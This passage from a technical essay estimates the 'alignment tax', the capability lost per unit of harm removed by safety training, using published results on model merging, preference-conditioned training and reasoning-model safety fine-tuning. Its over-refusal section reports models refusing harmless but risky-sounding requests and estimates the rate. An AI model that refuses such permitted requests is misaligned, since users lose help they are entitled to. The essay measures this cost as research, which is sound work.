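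Runs can fall short of the trade-off curve because the two objectives pull the model in opposite directions until training stalls. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get past such stalls by temporarily accepting a loss on one objective when the others gain enough. Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show how much a missing point can distort the estimated price. The more helpful of two single-objective models scored 1.91 for helpfulness and −1.23 for harmlessness, while the other scored −0.35 and 1.12. From these two models alone, the estimated price is 0.96 units of helpfulness per unit of harmlessness. But the new method's balanced model scored 1.93 and 0.18, so the first 1.41 units of harmlessness required no loss of helpfulness, and the remaining 0.94 had a price of 2.4 per unit.

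These scores come from learned reward models. When Tan and colleagues used another language model as the judge, the balanced model had the best harmlessness rating of the three and almost the best helpfulness rating, so hardly any trade-off remained for a shadow price to measure.

### Sweeping safety budgets

A developer can instead choose the harm limits and train the best model within each. In other fields this is called the ε-constraint method. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, apply it to a self-driving car whose rules conflict, for example when it has to make way for an ambulance without crossing a double yellow line. The procedure has four steps:

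1. Choose a grid of limits for every objective except one.
2. For each combination of limits, optimise the remaining objective.
3. Discard the combinations that no solution can meet.
4. Remove every solution that another solution dominates.

Wu and Lyu repeat this, optimising each objective in turn. They point out that the surviving solutions are undominated only among those the search explored. The result approximates the frontier if the grid is dense and the optimiser solves every problem exactly, but nobody can guarantee an exact solution when each problem is a language-model training run.

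Setting budgets instead of weights lets the developer choose where the models fall on the trade-off curve, and each run also gives a multiplier. Since the tax is the area under the price curve, the area estimated from the multipliers should match the measured loss. In the running example, the budgets are 4%, 12% and 20%. Averaging each pair of neighbouring prices, multiplying by the eight points between budgets and adding the results gives the full tax of 12.8 points. An estimate far from the measured loss would mean that some of the multipliers were wrong or the budgets were too far apart.

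The drawback is that every run has to continue until its multiplier settles. Huang and colleagues' calculation predicts the multiplier for any limit from one set of sampled responses, so it can help a developer choose a few limits worth training at.

The objective in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* is a weighted sum of several rewards, with limits on other scores, so the multiplier λ is in units of the weighted sum. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, humour has a weight of 0.2 and λ for the harm limit is 0.4, the shadow price in terms of helpfulness is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 units per unit of harm when humour and the KL penalty stay constant.

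### Merging separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoided training a separate model for every point on the trade-off curve. They trained one model per reward from a shared starting model, then averaged the models' weights in different proportions. Two training runs are enough to trace a curve between two rewards, because the intermediate models need no further training.

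Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs badly. Fine-tuning from the same starting model keeps the weights close together, and Rame and colleagues assume that each reward of the merged model is then at least the weighted average of the original models' rewards. A developer could get that same average by picking one of the original models at random for each prompt. The assumption, which held in their experiments, means that merging is never worse than random mixing.

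They compared merging with a full sweep of reward weights on two summarisation tasks. They scored each method by hypervolume, here the area between the curve and an ideal point, so smaller was better. Merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for the sweep on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. If the small difference on Reddit is real, some models in the sweep must have been below the frontier. Rame and colleagues note that the true frontier is unknown and must be defined relative to a training procedure. A better procedure can move it, and *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) tries to do this by rewriting the training prompts.

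Merged models can also miss the frontier by a wide margin. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with a model that has only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). Merging them equally gives (2, 0), where r₁ is −2 and r₂ is −5. The best model for equally weighted rewards is (2, −0.6), which has an average reward of −2.6, compared with −3.5 for the merged model. The merged model isn't on the frontier, because another model has the same r₁ and a higher r₂ of about −4.

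The merging proportions aren't prices either. At (2, 0), the point given by an equal merge, a small gain in r₁ along the merged curve loses 2.5 times as much r₂, rather than an equal amount. The price on the true frontier at the same r₁ is about 2.3, so in this case the slope of the merged curve is a fairly good estimate of the price, even though the curve is one unit too low.

Xie and colleagues improve on this by training each model on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, and then calculating the merging proportions that match the desired preference. In the example, this moves the merged model to about (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum. On a helpfulness–harmlessness task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24. Hypervolume here is the area of outcomes that the curve dominates, so larger is better.

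### Averaging a model with its earlier version

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used averaging to recover skills that a model loses during RLHF. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. As its reward rose, its reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got worse. Common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

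They then averaged the weights from before and after RLHF in various proportions. This gave a better trade-off curve between reward and retained skills than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. Replaying pretraining data did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

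Averaging only the layers nearest the input raised both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task use. They therefore divided the network into three blocks and chose a separate proportion for each. For general use, they recommend an average proportion of 0.2 for the post-RLHF weights in their formula.

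The table shows the results of this block-by-block averaging on two larger models. The win rate is against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

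Averaging improved every score, though some by very little. The original Zephyr models were therefore inside the frontier, and part of their apparent alignment tax was avoidable. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging didn't eliminate the tax.

Newer methods trace the curve between rewards better than plain averaging does. Xie and colleagues outperformed averaging in 2025 by merging better component models, and Lee and colleagues outperformed both methods in 2026 with a single model. These comparisons used reward scores, so they don't show that the new methods preserve more of a model's earlier skills.

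### One model for every preference

A preference-conditioned model takes the desired trade-off as an input, so one model can produce the whole curve. An early version, Rewards-in-Context (2024), puts target reward values in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on responses labelled with their scores. Panacea (2024) builds the preference into small matrices added to each layer. It trains on preferences drawn from a fixed distribution, and the choice of distribution can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues found that concentrating training on balanced preferences was the best of three fixed distributions for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for humour against helpfulness.

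Their own method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution of preferences during training. Each preference is written in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model is trained with reinforcement learning on a reward weighted to match. After each round, MAESTRO shifts the distribution towards the preferences with the lowest weighted reward.

The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related prompts. Larger hypervolumes are better, and the ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds.

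| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each of 11 weightings | 101.9 | – |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 ± 0.08 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 ± 0.11 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 ± 0.22 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 ± 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 ± 0.22 |

MAESTRO's curve matched or exceeded that of the separately trained models with less than a tenth of the compute. MAESTRO kept its lead when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse under those models.

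A better hypervolume doesn't guarantee better prices, because raising a whole curve by one point increases its hypervolume without changing any slope. Lee and colleagues prove that MAESTRO's models are near the frontier only if a single network can come close to the optimum for every preference at once. If each model's value of f − λh is within ε of the best possible, the average price between two neighbouring models can fall outside the range of their multipliers by up to ε divided by their difference in harm. When ε is half a point of accuracy, the error is at most 0.08 for models six percentage points of harm apart, but it can reach 0.5 for models one point apart. A developer who wants reliable prices from a conditioned model should therefore compare widely spaced preferences, or retrain separate models around the limit that matters.

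Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, combine objectives without retraining the language model. A separate reward model for each objective influences the choice of every token, which requires extra computation per token, and the user sets the objectives' weights. The responses maximise the weighted reward minus a KL penalty and a further penalty on making any option much less likely. Because of the further penalty, the ratio of the user's weights doesn't equal the price measured in reward net of the KL penalty.

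### Points that no weighting reaches

Suppose a developer has three models and scores each with a multiplier of 1.25.

| Harm (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy − 1.25 × harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 58 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 75 | 50.0 |

A multiplier above 1.25 selects the harmless model, and one below 1.25 selects the most accurate model. Neither of these dominates the middle model, but no weighting selects it, because an equal mix of the two gives 10% harm and 62.5% accuracy, compared with the middle model's 58% accuracy.

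Reducing harm from 20% to 10% loses 1.7 points of accuracy per percentage point of harm, and reducing it from 10% to zero loses 0.8. A developer who saw only the weighted results would conclude that the price is 1.25 throughout, and would expect the move from 20% to 10% to lose 12.5 points of accuracy rather than 17.

A budget sweep finds the middle model because it is the most accurate one with no more than 10% harm. Tchebycheff scalarisation instead measures how far each model falls short of an ideal on each objective, and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of 75% accuracy and no harm, the largest shortfalls are 25, 17 and 20 points, so this method also picks the middle model. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the method can reach every part of a frontier, but that taking the largest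 shortfall makes the objective non-smooth and slow to optimise. In the tests of *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed version was the most reliable on frontiers with large dents.

A developer who uses Tchebycheff weights still has to calculate the shadow price from the differences between models. In the example, the middle model is chosen whenever the weight on harm is between 0.85 and 2.5 times the weight on accuracy, so the shadow price can't be read from the weights.

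It is unclear how often dents like this matter in practice. Some apparent dents, like the one in the Hopper curve of Spoor and colleagues, come from imperfect training or noise. There may also be little trade-off to trace. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses a Tchebycheff method to improve the software that connects AI agents to their tools. On one coding benchmark, it found only two undominated designs in early rounds, and by the last round one design was best on both objectives.

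### When random mixing is a real option

A developer who can deploy two models can avoid the dent in the trade-off curve. Sending a random half of prompts to the model with 20% harm and the rest to the harmless one gives 4.5 points more accuracy than the middle model, and the correct shadow price is then 1.25. If the two models were trained from the same starting point, merging their weights into a single model may do at least as well.

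Random mixing makes sense when the harm is mild and the limit is meant to apply to the average. For example, a company that wants no more than 10% of replies to be too long could reasonably mix a concise model with a wordy one.

Choosing between the two models at random for each request makes much less sense when a single response can do serious damage. Someone who wants a harmful answer can resend the request, and after five attempts there is a 97% chance that at least one went to the less safe model. Assigning each user permanently to one model would prevent this, but it would leave half of the users with the less safe model, which has a harm rate of 20%.

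Mixing two models can also fail to help meet a limit on the average harm of the worst responses. Suppose 1% of one model's responses are severely harmful and none of the other's are. An equal mix halves the rate of severe responses to 0.5%, but the worst 0.5% of responses are still all severe, so their average harm doesn't fall.

### Checking a multiplier by retraining

To check a multiplier λ at budget d, a developer can train new models at slightly looser and tighter budgets, d + δ and d − δ, and calculate the slope between them:

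slope = (f(d + δ) − f(d − δ)) / 2δ.

In the running example, budgets of 5% and 3% give accuracies of 63.75% and 60.55%. The slope is 3.2/2 = 1.6, which matches the multiplier. If a trained model's harm rate differs from its budget, the denominator should be the measured difference in harm.

The two sides of the comparison have to measure the same thing, so if training included a KL penalty, f should be the reward minus that penalty. The multiplier should be an average over the end of training. The optimistic method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* does make the last value more reliable, though, by using recent changes in the constraint violation to anticipate the next one.

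Random variation between seeds limits how small δ can be. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and the developer trains n models at each budget, the slope's standard error is

s / (δ√(2n)).

Halving δ requires four times as many runs for the same precision. Suppose s is half a point of accuracy and the developer wants to estimate the shadow price to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, which requires a standard error of about 0.05.

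| δ (percentage points) | Seeds per budget | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 26 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

Lee and colleagues needed nine GPU-hours per run, so 100 runs would take more than 900 GPU-hours, about nine times as much as their eleven-model sweep.

A wide δ takes less compute but is less accurate if the price curve bends. This problem doesn't arise in the running example, because its price changes at a constant rate. But in the LARA experiment, the multiplier climbed more and more steeply as the limit tightened, so a slope measured between two widely spaced limits would probably be well above the price halfway between them.

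There is also no point in measuring the slope far more precisely than the multiplier. In the earlier example with ten seeds, the average multiplier has a standard error of 0.16. Five seeds per budget at δ = 1 give the slope the same standard error. The difference between slope and multiplier then has a standard error of 0.22, so a gap of more than about 0.44 would be good evidence that something is wrong. This test would detect a multiplier that is twice the true shadow price, but not one that is 10% too high.

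The developer should also compare both new models with models trained at d itself. Where the curve is concave, the correct price lies between the rate of loss from tightening the budget and the rate of gain from loosening it. For the three models with the dent, the slope between the outer two is 25/20 = 1.25, the same as the multiplier that weighting would give, so the check appears to succeed when the middle model is left out. Including it shows that tightening the budget from 10% loses 0.8 points of accuracy per percentage point, while loosening it gains 1.7.

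## Measuring the loss on capability tests

Checking a shadow price by retraining can take a hundred runs, whereas a before-and-after test needs only two models. Researchers test a model, give it safety training and test it again. Dividing the capability lost by the harm removed gives an average price. Few of these studies were designed to estimate a price, but several report enough data to calculate one.

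### InstructGPT's lost skills

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A first version, trained with ordinary RLHF, got worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed in updates that trained the model to predict pretraining text. The table shows results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The prompts for the four capability tests included a few worked examples.

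| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.196 |

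The pretraining text reversed all of the loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, it reversed only 15% of the loss on DROP, so the size of the recovery depends on how the model is prompted.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even a penalty 100 times the default didn't remove all the losses on capability tests, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is a reason to doubt that the KL term in a shadow price measures retained skill.

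The repair doubled the training time, so in Leike's terms it converted some of the performance tax into a development tax. The development tax was small, since fine-tuning the final model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

These results don't give a useful price for reducing harm. Ordinary RLHF lost 17.8 points on SQuAD and lowered toxicity by 0.003, or about 5,900 points per unit of toxicity. With the instruction to be respectful, the figure is about 640. With pretraining text and no instruction, toxicity rose slightly, so there was no reduction to price. The training data prioritized helpfulness, and InstructGPT mainly gained the ability to follow instructions. Labelers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

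### Small models lose and large models gain

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of several sizes to be both helpful and harmless. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models scored lower after this training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples, and stayed about the same when it did. RLHF on ordinary conversation likewise made small code models worse at programming and large ones better.

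Bai and colleagues warn that studies of small models alone could therefore lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They also mention a possible confounder. People gave their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited the large models better.

The baseline was a pretrained model with no instruction training, so a gain on these tests doesn't rule out a loss of capability from making the model harmless. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the same baseline in its formula for the alignment tax.

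Bai and colleagues also trained helpful-only models. It was much easier to get harmful responses from these, and they report a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in the trained models and the reward models. The tension seems weaker in larger models. Raising the weight on harmlessness in reward-model training from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy at judging helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

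### Safety training for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety training affects such models. Its main example, s1.1-32B, was a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had raised the model's accuracy but had also made it far more likely to answer harmful questions.

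Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1 on one of two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions. In the direct-refusal dataset, every answer has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, the answers contain long reasoning followed by a safe response. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure harm, they asked each model 1,000 questions from BeaverTails and had a classifier judge the answers.

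| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean accuracy | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 + direct refusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Direct refusal reduced harm by 59.6 percentage points and accuracy by 30.91 points, an average loss of 0.52 points of accuracy per point of harm removed. SafeChain reduced harm by 29.6 points and accuracy by 7.09 points, an average loss of 0.24.

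Direct refusal lost 0.52 points of accuracy per point of harm removed, which is a poor trade. A developer could get the same ratio by abandoning the reasoning training and going back to the original Qwen model, which would remove 43.7 points of harm and 22.64 points of accuracy. Direct refusal did bring harm much lower, though.

The average also hides large differences between tests:

| Test | Average price, direct refusal | Average price, SafeChain |
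|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

MATH-500 has the highest price under direct refusal and the lowest under SafeChain. The mean gives each test equal weight, even though AIME has only 30 questions. If every question counted equally, the price would be 0.62 for direct refusal and 0.18 for SafeChain. Neither weighting is uniquely correct, so an average price should be reported with the scores for each test.

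Direct refusal may have done so much damage because the model learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. The SafeChain paper offers some indirect support. It reports that forcing a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to skip its chain of thought raised the share of safe responses on one test from 36.4% to 99.7%, without any training. Brief thinking and safety may therefore go together in these models. Comparing the length of s1.1's reasoning on mathematics problems before and after safety training would test this explanation.

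### When there is no price to calculate

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, using GPQA to measure accuracy.

| Model | Safety data | Change in GPQA accuracy | Change in harmful answers | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Direct refusal | −23.24 | −59.6 | 0.39 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | −7.07 | −29.6 | 0.24 |
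| DeepSeek | Direct refusal | −15.16 | −44.4 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | −1.01 | −8.6 | 0.12 |
| LIMO | Direct refusal | −14.64 | −28.3 | 0.52 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | −8.08 | +1.0 | none |

Under SafeChain, LIMO became less accurate at science and its measured harm rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. That rise is well within the noise for 1,000 questions, so the harm rate may not have changed at all. Dividing the accuracy loss by the reduction in harm would give a price of −8, which could be misread as a large benefit. When the change in harm could be zero, the price could be almost anything, so it is better to report the two changes separately.

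The accuracy figures are noisy too. GPQA here has 198 questions, so DeepSeek's loss of 1.01 points is two questions. If we treat the two scores being compared as independent samples, the standard error of their difference on GPQA is about 5 points, so none of the three SafeChain losses on GPQA is clearly different from zero. The loss for s1.1 looks more reliable when we pool its three tests, because it answered 38 fewer questions correctly out of 728, with a standard error of about 14. The losses from direct refusal are far too large to be noise.

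Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. A saturated test could easily miss a real loss from safety training.

### Why the SafeChain study found no loss

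Unlike Huang and colleagues, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that fine-tuning two smaller DeepSeek reasoning models on the full dataset preserved their performance on six mathematics and coding tests. The last row of the table gives the percentage of safe responses to StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies.

| Test (%) | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | R1-8B before | R1-8B after |
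|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 81.0 | 79.5 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 83.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| AIME, mathematics | 40.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval, coding | 39.0 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| MBPP, coding | 38.9 | 49.7 | 28.3 | 29.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 39.3 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 40.5 |
| Safe responses | 36.4 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 62.3 |

Mean accuracy rose by 4.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 5.8 for the other, so the measured tax is negative. But most of the gain comes from a few surprising jumps, such as 24 points on HumanEval and 27 on AIME. Safety data is unlikely to have taught the models that much programming or mathematics. Jiang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, which makes these models prone to repetition, and added a repetition penalty on the coding tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be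 recovery from a test set-up that suited the models badly.

Both studies used MATH-500, and their results on it differ less than their conclusions do. R1-8B lost 3.4 points while its unsafe responses fell by 15.7 points, an average of 0.22 points lost per point of reduction in unsafe responses. The same ratio for s1.1 was 0.14. However, the loss for R1-8B is within the noise, and R1-7B had no loss.

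The training also differed in almost every respect:

| | Huang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with harmless requests | 0% | 55% |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Model size (billions of parameters) | 32 | 7 and 8 |

The harmless requests are probably important because they let the model practise its usual reasoning while it learns to refuse. The amount of training can't explain the larger loss in *Safety Tax*, since Jiang and colleagues trained on 16 times as many examples, counting repeats. But their learning rate was five times lower, which would also protect existing skills.

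Another explanation is that SafeChain's responses came from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so they resembled what the smaller DeepSeek models already wrote. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the tiny loss in their own DeepSeek model. But that model also became only slightly safer, so it may have changed less.

Jiang and colleagues ran one well-controlled comparison, in which they kept SafeChain's requests but replaced the responses with safe ones from GPT-3.5, which contain no chain of thought. After training on this data, R1-7B gave safe responses to 95.2% of StrongREJECT requests. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3 to 14.5, but its HumanEval score rose by 23.2 points. For the same model and safety gain, the average price is therefore 0.42 on LiveCodeBench and −0.39 on HumanEval.

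The two studies together show that the loss depends heavily on the training data and set-up, but they don't isolate the cause. Fine-tuning s1.1 on 1,000 SafeChain examples with and without harmless requests, at both learning rates, would do much to isolate it.

Some of a measured loss may be unrelated to safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding alignment-related text to a model's pretraining data lowered mean test scores by 2 to 4 points. The paper notes that earlier researchers had tuned the original data mixture on several of the same tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. A fair comparison would add the same amount of unrelated text to the baseline model's pretraining data.

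### Over-refusal

Mathematics and science tests mostly miss over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests, because their questions rarely sound dangerous. Yet this is the loss users are most likely to notice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured it with requests that sound risky but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

Yoon and colleagues needed a version of each model without safety training. For four open-weight models, they made one by finding the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to refusal and removing it from the weights. A judge model then compared the two versions' answers for helpfulness. They define the safety cost as the percentage of comparisons that the version without safety training wins.

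On the most borderline set of requests, refusals explained most of the loss. On the other two sets, refusal rates were often nearly equal, but the judge still found differences in quality. When both versions answered, they differed mainly in how practical and complete their answers were, which a test that only counts refusals would miss.

Removing a refusal direction might damage other abilities, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the same 8-billion-parameter base. They trained both on 60,000 general instructions in several languages, then trained one on 20,000 more general instructions and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. This is close to the ideal before-and-after test because the two models had the same amount of training.

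In English, the model without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons, so safety training clearly reduced helpfulness. In four other languages, it won 41.6% on average. This doesn't prove that safety training improved the answers, because the judge could call a tie. If 20% of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each win 40%. Measuring the tax requires the difference between the two models' win rates, which is zero when they are equally helpful.

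The results also suggest that the price of safety can vary by language within one model. In most of the released models, safety training made Chinese responses about as much safer as English ones but reduced their helpfulness more, so the average price was higher in Chinese. An average over all users would hide this difference. Qwen3 lost less helpfulness in some languages than in English, but mainly because its safety training had less effect there.

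Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model, because they have no access to its weights. The developer could run them on both the released model and a helpful-only version, and publish how often each one wrongly refuses and how often it responds harmfully. To calculate a shadow price from these rates, the developer would also need to know how common each kind of request is. Suppose that safety training cuts harmful responses to risky requests from 20% to 4%, and raises refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests from 2% to 10%. On the tests, wrong refusals rise by half a point for each point that harmful responses fall. If 1% of all requests are risky and 5% merely sound risky, then in every million requests the training prevents 1,600 harmful responses and causes 4,000 wrong refusals, or 2.5 wrong refusals for each harmful response prevented.

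### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. The conversational format may be part of the cause, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

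Accuracy tests can't detect a loss of calibration. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before training, with an average confidence of 70%, and 72 correctly afterwards, with an average confidence of 90%. The tax measured by accuracy is −2 points. But someone who checks only the answers the model is unsure of will now miss many more errors.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, argue that the alignment tax should include calibration. They found that post-training severely reduced calibration and made outputs less varied. Averaging the weights from before and after post-training recovered much of the calibration, and some of the averaged models were more accurate than either original.

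Neither paper measures the loss from safety training alone, because post-training teaches a model many things besides refusing harmful requests. A developer could estimate that loss by comparing the calibration of a helpful-only model with that of a model that also had safety training.

### Side effects on other values

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, apply the idea of a tax to a model's values. They asked four language models to judge actions in everyday scenarios, then tried to strengthen or weaken one value, such as security or the pursuit of power. Their dataset covers ten broad values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For each of the other values, they calculate

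side effect = average shift in the other value ÷ size of the gain in the target value.

This is an average price, with another value given up instead of capability. It has the same weakness as the LIMO result when the gain is small. Security rose by 0.08 when DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt contained two examples and by 0.02 when it contained four. A shift of 0.02 in some other value would count as a side effect of 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second.

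Chen and Shen mainly measure how strongly a model's values shift together across scenarios, which they treat as a loss of control whether or not the shifts are desirable. Training that made a model value both security and kindness more could therefore have a high tax. The measure is useful for detecting unintended changes, but it doesn't show what a model loses through safety training.

The paper's results include several checkpoints from the same training run, which most before-and-after studies lack. When DPO was used to reduce a small Qwen model's endorsement of power, the first large gain, of 0.125, raised the coupling between values by only 0.004. A further gain of 0.005 raised it by 0.005. The shadow price, measured as the increase in coupling per unit of gain, was therefore about 30 times higher for the last step than for the first. That would be a sharp rise, but the coupling score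 had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 in the paper's prompting experiments, so the difference could easily be noise.

### From an average price to the slope

If both models in a before-and-after test were on a concave trade-off curve, the average price would be a lower bound on the shadow price of tightening the limit further. In the running example, the average price is 0.8 and the shadow price is 1.6 at a 4% budget.

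Real safety training usually leaves the model below the curve, which raises the measured average price. Suppose the safe model in the running example has an accuracy of 45% instead of the best possible 62.2%. The measured average price is then 30/16, or about 1.9. This is higher than the shadow price, so the average is no longer a lower bound. Since nobody knows how far a real model is below the curve, the measured average could be above or below the shadow price.

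In the s1.1 results, moving from the SafeChain model to the direct-refusal model lowers the harm rate by 30 points and accuracy by 23.82 points, or 0.79 points of accuracy per point of harm. If both models were on the same concave curve, the shadow price of tightening would be at least 0.79 at a harm rate of 0.8%, well above the average of 0.52 from s1.1. But the two models were trained on different data, so they may not be on the same curve. If training on better data produced a model with 0.8% harm and 55% accuracy, the average price from s1.1 would fall to 0.14, and 0.79 would not measure the best achievable trade-off.

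A before-and-after test is more informative about the total tax. If the baseline is the most capable model the developer could have trained without a safety limit, the measured loss is an upper bound on the performance tax, because the best safe model is at least as accurate as the safe model tested. R1-7B clearly did not meet this condition, since its coding scores rose after safety training.

To estimate the slope more closely, a developer can repeat the test with the same data and method at two or three strengths near the chosen limit. The results show how much capability the model would lose if this training were slightly stricter, which is often what the developer needs to know. The differences will be small, so the tests need many more questions than GPQA's 198. If accuracy is around 50% and the two models' scores are independent, measuring a one-point loss with a standard error of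 half a point takes about 20,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, because they will get many of the same ones right.

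## Separating the cost of the requirement from the cost of the method

Consider again the safe model that scores 45% when the best possible within the 4% limit is 62.2%. Of the 30 points of accuracy it has lost, the limit accounts for only 12.8. The other 17.2 are the model's distance from the frontier, and better training could recover them. If the baseline is the most capable model,

measured loss = (best accuracy without a limit − best accuracy within it) + (best accuracy within it − the safe model's accuracy).

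A shadow price measures only movement along the frontier, which is the first bracket. But poor training can distort a measured slope as well as a total. Suppose the same training at an 8% budget gives 57.8% accuracy, ten points below the best possible. Between the earlier model and this one, accuracy falls by 3.2 points per percentage point of harm removed, while the true average along the frontier over that range is 1.4.

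Nobody can observe the 62.2% in a real system, but comparing methods can reveal avoidable losses. If another method starts from the same model, reaches the same level of safety and loses less accuracy, the requirement did not cause the difference. The comparison cannot show that the remaining loss is unavoidable. A method that reached 58% accuracy would prove that 13 of the 30 points were avoidable, but 4.2 of the remaining 17 would also be avoidable in a way nobody had yet found.

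### Changing only a few directions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a small correction to each. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of input directions it can respond to. At rank 1, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

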